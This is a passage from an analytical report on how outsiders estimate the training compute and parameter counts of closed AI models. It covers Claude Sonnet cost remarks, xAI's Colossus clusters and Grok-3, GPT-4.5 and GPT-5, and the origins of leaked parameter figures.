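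In late 2024, a forum commenter estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute from a $100 million figure that Amodei had mentioned that June, assuming it applied to that model. The commenter got 7e25 to 1e26 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour, and about 4e25 at Amazon's higher prices. Amodei's January 2025 remark makes the first estimate unlikely. The second is close to Epoch AI's figure and to the 4e25 from the later forum conversion, but both forum figures started from something Amodei said about cost, so only Epoch AI's imputation offers separate evidence.

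### Did Anthropic use a larger model to train Sonnet?

Amodei's denial that a larger model was involved contradicts a report SemiAnalysis published seven weeks earlier. On 11 December 2024, Patel and colleagues claimed that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus, a larger model that it had announced but never released. They wrote that Opus performed well, but that Anthropic kept it for internal use because selling it made little economic sense. They said Anthropic used Opus to generate synthetic data and for reward modeling, in which a model scores another model's answers during training. They wrote that this improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet "significantly" without changing its running cost much.

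They didn't identify a source for any of this. Two days later, Erdil (2024) also wrote in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had likely learned from a larger model. He reasoned more generally that Sonnet's speed and price suggested it was much smaller than GPT-4, and that learning from a larger model is one way for a small model to perform so well. This makes the claim plausible, but it isn't evidence of what Anthropic did.

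The evidence that Anthropic planned to release Opus is stronger than the evidence that it used the model to train Sonnet. In November, Willison (2024) quoted a Bloomberg article reporting that Anthropic had removed its wording about Opus 3.5 from its website. A spokesperson called this a marketing decision to show only available and benchmarked models. Amodei had said in a podcast interview that Anthropic still planned to release Opus, but he repeatedly declined to give a date.

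The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* interpreted Amodei's January denial as a response to the story about Opus and synthetic data. That is almost certainly right, since he attributed the claim he was denying to "some rumors".

Both statements could be true if they refer to different versions of Sonnet. Patel and colleagues were explaining the "new" Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, while the training dates Amodei gave fit the June model. Anthropic could have trained the June version without Opus and then used Opus to improve it. But Amodei did not distinguish between the versions. In the same passage he wrote that Sonnet "remains notably ahead" of DeepSeek's model on many tests, and the October version was current by then, so a reader would naturally take his denial to cover it. If he was relying on the difference between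 versions, his statement was accurate but misleading.

SemiAnalysis described Opus as contributing after pretraining, through synthetic data and reward modeling. Amodei's denial would cover both uses, because it wasn't limited to pretraining. He ruled out training "in any way" that involved a larger or more expensive model.

The third possibility is that Opus existed but was not used to train Sonnet. Amodei never denied that Anthropic had trained Opus. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that AI companies sometimes use their extra chips to train larger models that "are not yet ready", or that need more than one attempt. He was writing about the industry in general, but an unreleased Opus would fit that description. If Opus was held back for either reason, SemiAnalysis was wrong to report that it had performed well enough to release.

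This third explanation is the most likely. Amodei had direct knowledge, made a sweeping denial under his own name and would have gained little by making a false denial so broad. SemiAnalysis gave a detailed account but no way to check it. Still, Amodei had a motive to deny it. If Sonnet had depended on an expensive larger model, "a few $10M's" would have left out much of the cost of creating it, and his comparison with DeepSeek would have been unfair.

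The missing amount could have been large. The late-2024 forum commenter guessed that Opus might have taken about four months on 50,000 H100s, or $300 million at $2 per chip-hour. Opus was unreleased, but the guess shows how an accurate figure for Sonnet's final run could have left out a cost several times as large.

The dispute also affects the compute estimate. A model that learns from a stronger one can score better than its own training compute would suggest, so imputing its compute from its scores would give too high a figure. SemiAnalysis's account, if right, is therefore another reason to think 3.6e25 FLOP is too high for Sonnet itself. If Amodei is right, any overestimate must come from Anthropic's other methods.

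### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the estimate that came from the remark

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. In a review in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted it among a new generation of models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP, over ten times the compute he attributed to GPT-4. He later added a note to the post, reporting that Anthropic had contacted him to say that 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, though future models would be much bigger.

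The figure is second-hand, but Mollick attributed it directly to Anthropic and changed his article because of it. TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s latest flagship AI might not have been incredibly costly to train* reported that the message came from the company's public relations staff. TechCrunch asked Anthropic to confirm it but had received no answer by publication.

The message is unusual because it includes a limit in FLOP as well as a price. It also corrected an outside guess with a single sentence from the company. Mollick follows these models closely, yet he had put 3.7 Sonnet in the wrong class. A less definite estimate, such as "probably between 1e25 and 3e26 FLOP", would have been consistent with the message.

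Epoch AI's range for 3.7 Sonnet, 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP, can't be tested this way because it came from the comment about cost. The lower end equals Epoch AI's estimate for Mistral Large, a French model that reportedly cost less than €20 million. Epoch AI had converted that cost to compute by assuming €1.90 per chip-hour and 30 percent utilization. Anthropic told Mollick that 3.7 Sonnet didn't reach 1.0e26 FLOP, the upper end of the range. Epoch AI may have chosen that limit for this reason, or it may have converted the cost generously.

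The central estimate of 3.4e25 FLOP is close to the geometric mean of the range's two ends, 3.3e25, so it seems to add no information about the model beyond the limits Epoch AI set.

Anthropic's description of what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost to train gives little support to Epoch AI's compute estimate for the model. Epoch AI imputed 3.6e25 FLOP for 3.5 Sonnet from its test scores and derived 3.4e25 for its successor from the training cost. Anthropic described the two models' costs in almost the same words, so the cost method would also give about 3.4e25 for 3.5 Sonnet, within 6 percent of the imputed value. But that figure is the middle of a ninefold range and could be close by chance. At $3 per GPU-hour and 40 percent utilization, a cost of $40 million gives only 1.9e25, about half the imputed value.

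Epoch AI's estimates for the next Claude models build on its estimate for 3.5 Sonnet. It puts Claude Sonnet 4 at 5.0e25 FLOP because Anthropic may have scaled it up from 3.5 Sonnet. It puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5e26 FLOP, partly because a larger model almost certainly used more compute than 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI grades both estimates as speculative. If 3.5 Sonnet took about half the compute that Epoch AI imputed, the Sonnet 4 estimate has the weaker basis, because Epoch AI also based the Opus 4 estimate on a comparison with GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

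## What does a reported cluster size say about a training run?

Anthropic described its Claude models by cost, as in "a few tens of millions of dollars", while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has mostly described its Grok models by the number of chips in its data centers around Memphis, Tennessee. From xAI's statements, Epoch AI estimated that Grok-3 took 4.6e26 FLOP, about 22 times its figure for GPT-4. A chip count only limits how much computing a developer could have done. To estimate a training run, an outsider also needs to know how many of the chips worked on it, for how long and how efficiently. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the compute estimate based on hardware evidence is about four times the one based on the model's test scores.

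### What can go wrong between chips and operations?

A reported cluster size supplies only one of the four inputs to the hardware formula, the number of chips, and even that can be misleading because chips differ in power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), a timeline of xAI's first Memphis data center, lists 30,000 Nvidia B200 chips that xAI added in July 2025. They raised the site's capacity by 76,000 "H100-equivalents", because Epoch AI counts one B200 as about 2.5 of the older H100s. Counting every chip at the site as an H100 would therefore underestimate its capacity.

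The table gives an example of each further step and shows how far apart the highest and lowest readings are.

| Step | Example | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Installed or running | Colossus 1, autumn 2025: 276,000 or 209,000 H100-equivalents | 1.3 |
| All chips or a part | Colossus 1, February 2025: 200,000 or 150,000 chips | 1.3 |
| Training time | GPT-4.5: 165 or 90 days | 1.8 |
| Number format | H100: 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic | 2.0 |
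| Utilization | 50 or 30 percent | 1.7 |

In September 2025, xAI had removed some of the chillers at Colossus 1 and was adding cooling towers, so Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's working capacity by a quarter until November, though the chips presumably stayed in the building. Epoch AI also counts 200,000 chips at the site on the day xAI reported "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs". Because xAI wrote "jobs", it is unclear whether any single job used all 150,000.

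Taking the highest reading at every step gives nearly 11 times as much compute as taking the lowest. Real errors partly cancel, but several of them usually push an estimate in the same direction. A cluster's size is a maximum, so an estimate that ignores idle chips, chips on other work and lost days will be too high. However, an outsider who assumes 16-bit arithmetic for an 8-bit run will get a figure that is too low.

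The company training on a cluster may not be its owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, since some developers mostly rent. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to take all the capacity of xAI's Colossus 1, so the number of chips there is no longer evidence of the size of a new Grok model.

### Is the Grok-3 estimate as precise as its label?

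According to Epoch AI's timeline, Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100s running by 2 September 2024. By 17 February 2025 it had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 of the similar H200s. xAI released Grok-3 that month. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* reports Musk saying that Grok-3's pretraining used 100,000 H100s and ten times as much compute as Grok-2.

At 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, that cluster would perform

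100,000 chips × 9.89e14 FLOP per second × 86,400 seconds × 0.40 = 3.4e24 FLOP per day.

The run would need 135 days to reach 4.6e26 FLOP. The two dates are 168 days apart, so the estimate is possible and would leave about a month for everything after pretraining. At 30 percent utilization, the run would need 180 days and wouldn't fit unless xAI added some of the newer chips partway through.

Another figure points to a smaller run. R&D World reports that Grok-3 used about 200 million GPU-hours and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B about 31 million H100-hours. Llama's training took 3.8e25 FLOP, which is 34 percent of what its chips could have done in that time. At the same rate, Grok-3's hours would have produced 2.4e26 FLOP, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate.

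| Starting point | Grok-3 compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 10 times Epoch AI's figure for Grok-2 | 3.0e26 |
| 15 times Epoch AI's figure for Grok-2 | 4.5e26 |
| 200 million H100-hours, 16-bit, 30 to 50 percent utilization | 2.1e26 to 3.6e26 |
| 200 million H100-hours, 8-bit, 30 to 50 percent utilization | 4.3e26 to 7.1e26 |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 4.6e26 |

Epoch AI's later work on Grok-4 raises the same difficulty. Epoch AI estimated that Grok-4 took 246 million H100-hours by scaling up from what it knew of Grok-3, so Grok-3 must have taken fewer. Even 246 million hours would yield Grok-3's 4.6e26 FLOP only at 53 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, slightly above the typical range. The figures are easiest to reconcile if xAI did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, since Epoch AI's totals count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. If xAI used 16-bit numbers throughout, the true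 total was probably nearer 3e26.

In its mid-2025 list of large models, Epoch AI marks nine estimates as "High-precision". For seven of them, the developer either reported the total training compute or gave enough detail to calculate it from parameters and data. The other two, for Grok-2 and Grok-3, are based on training time, available hardware, and statements from xAI and Musk. In its notes on Grok-4, Epoch AI describes xAI's public statements as "often vague".

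The label is defensible for Grok-3 if it means the same as the "Confident" grade, which allows a factor of 3 in either direction. Every row in the table is within a factor of 2.2 of Epoch AI's figure. But all the rows depend on what xAI chose to say, so they could all be wrong together. xAI was raising money and competing for engineers, so it had reason to make both its cluster and its training run sound large.

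Later evidence supports the chip count. Musk's breakdown of the chips at Colossus 1 added up to 230,000 once the B200s had arrived. When Anthropic announced its deal for the site, it reported over 220,000 chips and more than 300 megawatts of power. Anthropic was paying for those chips and had no reason to inflate Musk's figure. Cleanview, an energy data company, estimates the site's total power supply at about 500 megawatts, enough to run that many chips, partly by counting gas turbines in satellite images. None of this shows how long xAI trained Grok-3 or what share of the cluster it used, so the rest of the calculation still depends on xAI's word.

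The label is harder to justify for Grok-2. Tom's Hardware noted that xAI had not widely disclosed the hardware behind that model, and the estimate relies on comparisons with GPT-4 and Grok-3. Epoch AI's two Grok figures differ by a factor of 15, the higher of the two ratios Musk gave. Using his other ratio, 10, would either lower the Grok-3 estimate to 3.0e26 FLOP or raise the Grok-2 estimate to 4.6e25.

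### Why do two methods disagree about GPT-4.5?

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 without saying how much compute it used to train the model. Epoch AI estimated 6.4e25 FLOP from the model's benchmark scores. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated the cluster size and training time, because it had more evidence about those than about the number of operations. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days (both ranges are 10th to 90th percentile).

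Epoch AI used these ranges to calculate cost, but they also imply an amount of training compute. The middle column below uses the geometric mean of each range. The utilizations are typical of large runs, and the peak speed is for 16-bit numbers.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Chip-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
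| Utilization | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 9.2e25 | 2.6e26 | 7.1e26 |
| Ratio to the imputed 6.4e25 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 11 |

The middle value is 4.1 times the imputed one, and even the value in the low column is higher than the imputed one. The low value assumes a small cluster, a short run and poor utilization, which are unlikely to have occurred together. With the middle cluster size and duration, the imputed figure would be right only if OpenAI's utilization was below 10 percent.

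The imputation is more likely to be wrong. A miss by a factor of 4.1 is unusual for the method but within its 90 percent interval, which extends to a factor of 5.0. GPT-4.5 was also a difficult case. The largest model in Epoch AI's published accuracy test was Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8e25 FLOP, so the method was untested at GPT-4.5's scale. Near the top of a benchmark, a large increase in compute may add only a point or two.

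The underestimate is surprising, though, because imputation usually overestimates the compute of well-made models. If the estimate was four times too low, either OpenAI got less from its compute than the developers of the comparison models did, or the benchmarks missed much of what the extra compute achieved.

The hardware estimate could also be wrong about which chips trained the model. Epoch AI identified the cluster as a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and sized it from satellite images and another firm's estimate. It thought training "likely began in May, ended in September". Satellite images can't show whose model the chips were training, or whether OpenAI had all of them. If OpenAI used only about 15,000 chips, a quarter of the middle estimate, the two methods would agree. But that would have been a very small cluster for OpenAI's largest model at a time when xAI was training on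 100,000 chips.

Elsewhere, Epoch AI seems to give the hardware more weight. In the same list that gives 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, it groups the model with Grok-3 as "next-generation" and suggests that Claude Opus 4 might be comparable to both, although its compute figure for Grok-3 is seven times as high. It later expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than the roughly $500 million it estimated for Grok-4. At $2 per chip-hour, the middle column comes to $370 million, while 6.4e25 FLOP at 40 percent utilization would have cost $90 million. A total between 1e26 and 5e26 FLOP fits the evidence better than the imputed 6.4e25, but OpenAI has given no figure that could settle the question.

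### Had Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt?

Outsiders can test some claims about clusters without relying on the owner, because the equipment that powers and cools the chips is often large enough to see from above. In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis data center, had reached one gigawatt. Tom's Hardware reported in *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* that satellite imagery showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts. According to 3DTested, which republished the article, Epoch AI had published the imagery, and the one-gigawatt figure was based on an assumed 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

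Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives an even lower figure for what was running at the site, 239 megawatts of IT power (power for computing equipment) on 13 January. This is compatible with the cooling figure, because cooling capacity is the most heat the site could remove, and a growing site may install cooling before it needs it. Epoch AI's timeline shows one new array of coolers almost complete that day and two more under construction.

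The 239 megawatts correspond to a first cluster of about 110,000 Blackwell chips, a fifth of the number behind Musk's claim. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, later gave this cluster's "compute power" as about 210 megawatts in its prospectus. That is roughly 1.9 kilowatts per chip, and at that rate 550,000 chips would draw just over a gigawatt. So Musk's numbers were consistent with each other, but they were for what xAI planned to build rather than what it had running.

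Some of the physical evidence for the smaller figure came out before the prospectus. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted seven 35-megawatt turbines, or 245 megawatts, at the disused power plant that supplies the site. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in an image from the same month, enough to cool about 200 megawatts. Epoch AI's current timeline is less independent, because Epoch now also uses the prospectus to work out which chips were running and when.

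In its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* filed on 20 May 2026, SpaceX reports a "nameplate compute draw" for its AI business of 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024, 0.8 at the end of 2025 and 1 at the end of March 2026. "Nameplate" ordinarily refers to the maximum power that installed equipment is rated to draw. Actual consumption would be lower even with every chip busy, since Epoch AI puts the average draw during training at about three-quarters of the peak.

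SpaceX also says that Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power". Subtracting the 300 to 340 megawatts at Colossus 1 leaves about 0.7 gigawatts for Colossus 2, more than two months after Musk claimed a full gigawatt for it. In the same document, SpaceX calls itself the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". By its own figures, that was true in March only if the two sites counted as one cluster.

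The next table compares SpaceX's figures with Epoch AI's, in megawatts. Where Epoch AI has no estimate for the exact date, the table shows its estimates from before and after that date.

| Date | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | Epoch AI's total | SpaceX's nameplate figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 139 to 278 | 0 | 139 to 278 | 300 |
| End of 2025 | 340 | 239 | 579 | 800 |
| End of March 2026 | 340 | 239 to 490 | 579 to 830 | 1,000 |
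| Mid-June 2026 | 340 | 946 | 1,286 | none |

SpaceX's figure is higher every time, as expected if SpaceX counted chips when they were installed and Epoch AI counted them once they could run. At the end of 2025 the gap was 221 megawatts. The second cluster at Colossus 2, which Epoch AI dates to April 2026, has 220 megawatts of compute power according to the prospectus. The close match is partly luck, because SpaceX rounds its totals to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, but SpaceX may well have counted this cluster months before the chips were running. Its figure of 0.3 gigawatts for the end of 2024 also suggests that xAI had already installed most of the second 100,000 chips at Colossus 1. If so, Grok-3 might have had more hardware available in the last weeks of its training than the 100,000 chips Musk mentioned.

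A prospectus carries legal liability, which makes SpaceX's figures more trustworthy than Musk's announcement. But the table of nameplate figures is marked as unaudited, and investors had no obvious way to check them. Satellite images have limits too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares visible features with company announcements, using Colossus as one of two case studies, and identifies where images are inconclusive. Images can show that a cluster is too big for its cooling, for example, but not whether its chips are training one model, training several or serving customers.

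Outsiders were also too optimistic about Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that the site would pass one gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling, in February 2026. xAI had projected a 12-month build, and land clearing began at the end of February 2025, so the forecast matched the company's own schedule. Epoch AI now estimates that the site had only 490 megawatts of IT power in early April and 946 in mid-June. Musk's gigawatt claim was therefore about five months early, and the outside forecast was early by at least a month or two.

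### Did GPT-5 use less compute than GPT-4.5?

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The next month, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that GPT-5's final training run had very likely been smaller than GPT-4.5's. If so, GPT-5 was the first numbered GPT model to use less training compute than the one before it.

Epoch AI based its argument on the options OpenAI had rather than on its hardware. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, the stage that follows it. From about September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that with these methods a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. It illustrates this by comparing a developer that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million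 on post-training with one that spends $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

That explains how OpenAI could have used less compute, but not why it would have chosen to. It could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got a better one. Epoch AI says this would have needed more experiments, more high-quality training data and more time. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding, and people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023.

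The argument is plausible, but it includes no chip count, training time or token count for GPT-5, and Epoch AI cites no statement from OpenAI about the size of the run. The closest thing to an insider figure in the essay is Sam Altman's tweet that OpenAI would have "well over 1 million GPUs brought online" by the end of 2025. That was a target for total capacity after GPT-5's release, and Epoch AI thought it probably included older chips.

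Epoch AI's conclusion that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 fits best with the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, 2.6e26 FLOP. If that estimate is right, GPT-5 could have used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and still have used less than GPT-4.5. If the imputed estimate of 6.4e25 FLOP is right, the conclusion requires GPT-5 to have used less than about three times GPT-4's compute, which is much harder to be confident of without any details of the run.

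The claim also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing had nearly doubled in a year. It also acknowledges that "training compute" is hard to define when a larger model generates training data for a smaller one. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 this way, some of the compute used to train GPT-4.5 arguably belongs in GPT-5's total, although it would not count under the European Commission's guidelines.

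Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training was growing too fast to remain a small part of the total for much more than a year. No one seems to have tested that prediction against a published compute figure.

There also seems to be no public estimate for any other closed model released in 2026 that starts from a known cluster and training time. Epoch AI doesn't use imputation for reasoning models, so that method can't supply the missing estimates. Epoch AI has projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but it extrapolated that number from past trends rather than measuring particular models.

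The most specific clue is SpaceX's statement in its May prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. The first cluster there has the computing capacity of about 278,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, it would perform 9.5e26 FLOP in 100 days, and the first two clusters together would perform 1.9e27. Neither total is an estimate for Grok 5, because SpaceX didn't say when the run started, how long it would last or what share of the chips it used. By June, SpaceX was sharing the site with Anthropic.

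## How trustworthy are the parameter counts attributed to closed models?

Estimating training compute from a model and its data, rather than from chips, requires a parameter count. Several counts for closed models have circulated as inside knowledge. Besides GPT-4's 1.8 trillion, four became especially well known, but only the 340 billion reported for Google's PaLM 2 came from company documents. The 100 trillion once attributed to GPT-4 came from a second-hand remark by a chip company's chief executive, and the figures in two papers by Microsoft researchers came from public articles.

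Outsiders have also estimated a model's size from its price and speed, the numbers its interface returns, or its accuracy on questions about obscure facts. These estimates can differ from the circulating counts by a factor of ten or more.

### Where did GPT-4's 100 trillion parameters come from?

In August 2021 the chip company Cerebras announced a system of 192 linked machines for very large models. VentureBeat's *Cerebras CS-2 brain-scale chip can power AI models with 120 trillion parameters* (2021) quotes its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, as promising support for up to 120 trillion parameters. The largest models at the time had about one trillion. In WIRED's *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, Feldman conceded that nobody had yet built a model that large, but said, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." He added that it wouldn't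 be ready for several years.

Feldman's company, Cerebras, had talked to engineers at OpenAI, and Sam Altman was an investor in it. But Feldman was passing on what he had heard about a plan, and he was selling hardware for models of just that size. GPT-4 finished training only a year later, so either OpenAI's plan changed or he was describing some later model. When WIRED asked Altman whether a GPT 100 times larger than GPT-3 would be smarter, he said it was hard to be sure but that he was optimistic. A model that size would have 17.5 trillion parameters, about a sixth of Feldman's number, so Altman's answer doesn't support it.

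People who repeated the number usually left out that it came from Feldman and that he had said "several years". By early 2023 it was circulating in a chart comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4. Altman flatly rejected the chart in an interview that January, but he didn't give the correct figure.

Some arithmetic would have raised doubts about the 100 trillion figure earlier. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Training a dense model with 100 trillion parameters on that many tokens would take 1.8e26 FLOP, about eight times GPT-4's leaked total, and would have occupied the cluster described in the leak for more than two years. A mixture of experts could have needed far less computation, but a company serving the model would still have to keep every parameter in memory. At 16 bits each, 100 trillion parameters take up 200 terabytes, so a single copy would fill 2,500 of the 80-gigabyte A100 chips.

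### Two Microsoft papers, two sizes for ChatGPT

In October 2023, Singh, Cambronero and colleagues compared their own small code-writing model with larger ones in *CodeFusion*. Their results table gives 20 billion parameters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. They cited no source for that number and didn't mark it as an estimate. The whole team worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, so many readers took the figure for an accidental disclosure.

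"CodeFusion" listed ChatGPT at 20 billion parameters. Its authors later withdrew the paper, explaining that they had taken the number from a Forbes article without citing it and had no direct knowledge of the model's size.

Nothing else in the paper could have tested the 20-billion-parameter figure. On the Python task, the first answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.6, compared with 82.5 for a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and 80.1 for the 350-million-parameter CodeGen. CodeGen had the advantage of extra training on the task. Even so, GPT-3 was 500 times larger and scored only 2.4 points higher, so the test can't distinguish a model with 20 billion parameters from one with 175 billion.

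Fourteen months later, *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Microsoft's health AI group and the University of Washington, tested language models on finding and correcting errors in clinical notes. It listed approximate sizes for most of the models: 1.76 trillion parameters for GPT-4, 300 billion for o1-preview, 200 billion for GPT-4o, 175 billion each for ChatGPT and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 billion for o1-mini and 8 billion for GPT-4o mini. These numbers, too, spread as a Microsoft leak.

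In the version dated 3 January 2025, Ben Abacha and colleagues say they took the estimates "from public articles only" and can't vouch for them. A footnote lists five web addresses, including Thompson's lifearchitect.ai, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge and a shortened link that hides its destination. The GPT-4 figure, 1.76 trillion, is George Hotz's total from June 2023.

The two papers also contradict each other, with one giving ChatGPT 20 billion parameters and the other 175 billion, nearly nine times as many. For a dense model trained on the same number of tokens, estimated training compute would differ by the same factor. If both figures had come from OpenAI, they would match. The 175 billion is GPT-3's published size, so whoever first applied it to ChatGPT may have assumed the size hadn't changed.

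The guesses also affected how Ben Abacha and colleagues presented their results. They grouped the models by size and put GPT-4o mini in the same class as Phi-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini found the sentence containing the error about twice as often as Phi-3, which looks impressive if the models are equal in size but less so if GPT-4o mini was much larger. They placed Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash among the models of 100 billion to 300 billion parameters without giving any size for it.

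In both cases, readers mistook an outsider's guess for a leak because the paper carried the name of a company that might have inside information. Microsoft may well have known how large OpenAI's models were, but that is no reason to think its medical researchers did. Even an employee who knew a partner's trade secret would be unlikely to publish it in a column of a results table. Once the guess was in print, people could cite Microsoft researchers for it instead of a magazine or a blog, which made it look better supported.

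### Is the PaLM 2 leak any better?

The PaLM 2 figures have a much clearer origin than the GPT-4 figures from Hotz and SemiAnalysis, neither of whom said what kind of evidence they had. In May 2023, within a week of Google's announcement of PaLM 2, CNBC reported that it had seen internal documents stating that the model had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Readers still have to trust CNBC's account of the documents.

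Google's public statements provide a partial check. It described the largest PaLM 2 model as significantly smaller than the original PaLM, but trained with more compute. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, which comes to 2.5e24 FLOP. If PaLM 2 was also a dense model, the leaked figures give

6 × 340 billion × 3.6 trillion = 7.3e24 FLOP.

The figures CNBC reported for PaLM 2, 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens, imply 37 percent fewer parameters than PaLM and 2.9 times the training compute. This matches Google's statement that PaLM 2 is smaller than PaLM but used more compute. The leaked figures would have contradicted Google if the parameter count had been above PaLM's 540 billion, or if the token count had been below about 1.2 trillion. The match doesn't rule out fabrication, because Google had already made its statement when CNBC published.

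The parameter and token counts are somewhat less likely to be invented because they imply about 11 training tokens per parameter, roughly half the Chinchilla ratio that analysts were using in 2023. Someone inventing plausible figures for the same compute would more likely have chosen about 250 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens.

PaLM 2 is also the only one of the four cases with a token count, so only its training compute can be calculated without further guesswork.

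### What did OpenAI's interface reveal about GPT-3.5 Turbo?

In 2024, two groups of researchers found a way to work out the width of OpenAI's models through its API. Width is the length of the list of numbers a language model uses to represent the text so far. In its last step, the model multiplies this list by a fixed table to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the width is 4,000, even 100,000 scores can vary in only 4,000 independent directions. A researcher who collects enough sets of scores can count these directions to find the width.

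The width of a dense model limits its likely size, because

parameters ≈ 12 × number of layers × width².

GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives an estimate of 174 billion parameters, close to the published 175 billion. The interface doesn't reveal the number of layers, but developers usually keep depth roughly proportional to width.

One group inferred a width for GPT-3.5 Turbo that is typical of dense models with about 7 billion parameters. The other measured the width exactly and withheld it at OpenAI's request. Neither result supports or refutes the 20 billion figure. The formula counts one feed-forward part per layer, but a mixture of experts has many, so a narrow model could still have 20 billion parameters or far more. OpenAI also updated GPT-3.5 Turbo several times under the same name, so the researchers may not have measured the version that people were discussing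 in 2023.

### How do price and speed indicate size?

A model with fewer active parameters can generate tokens faster and more cheaply, so its speed and price give some idea of its size.

In December 2024, Erdil estimated GPT-4o's size from its price and speed. OpenAI was charging $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. It served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second to each user, and GPT-4 Turbo at no more than about 55. Erdil used an internal Epoch AI model of serving costs, assumed Nvidia H200 chips at $3 per hour, and calculated how fast and how cheaply they could run GPT-4 and scaled-down copies of it. He found that a model had to be much smaller than GPT-4 to run comfortably at more than 100 tokens per second. Allowing for OpenAI's profit margin, he put GPT-4o at about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion parameters,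 and warned that this could easily be off by a factor of 2.

Anthropic served Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 60 tokens per second and charged $15 per million output tokens. Erdil thought a very well-optimized system might just break even running the original GPT-4 at that speed and price. Since Anthropic presumably made a profit, Sonnet had to be significantly smaller than GPT-4. Sonnet also kept most of its speed on very long texts. Erdil guessed that it had about 400 billion parameters.

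Both estimates depend on GPT-4's leaked size. If GPT-4 had only the trillion parameters that Semafor reported, an eighth of it would be 125 billion. The estimates also assume that the newer models used about the same proportion of their parameters for each token. A model an eighth the size of GPT-4 would then have about 35 billion active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion, not many more, but its total of 1.6 trillion is seven times that model's total. A larger total requires more memory, but a company with many users can spread the cost among them. Price and speed are therefore better evidence for active parameters than for the total.

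Erdil and MEDEC (Ben Abacha and colleagues) give sizes for three of the same models. For GPT-4, both repeat the 2023 leaks. For GPT-4o, both give 200 billion parameters, but these can't count as two independent results, because Erdil's estimate was public about two weeks before MEDEC appeared, and the articles behind MEDEC's figure may have used the same prices and the same GPT-4 rumor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Erdil's 400 billion is more than twice MEDEC's 175 billion. Erdil's figure is more credible because Anthropic charged more for Sonnet than OpenAI did for GPT-4o and served it about half as fast, which suggests that Sonnet was the larger model, while MEDEC lists it as the smaller.

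### Can obscure facts reveal a model's size?

A model can work out a sum it has never seen, but it has to store facts such as the year a little-known museum opened. Each parameter holds about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge, so *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the size of closed models from their answers to factual questions.

Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity and later dropped 89 as ambiguous or wrong. Many ask for founding years or for the work of little-known computer scientists. He put the questions to 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line to their scores:

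share of correct answers ≈ 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.242.

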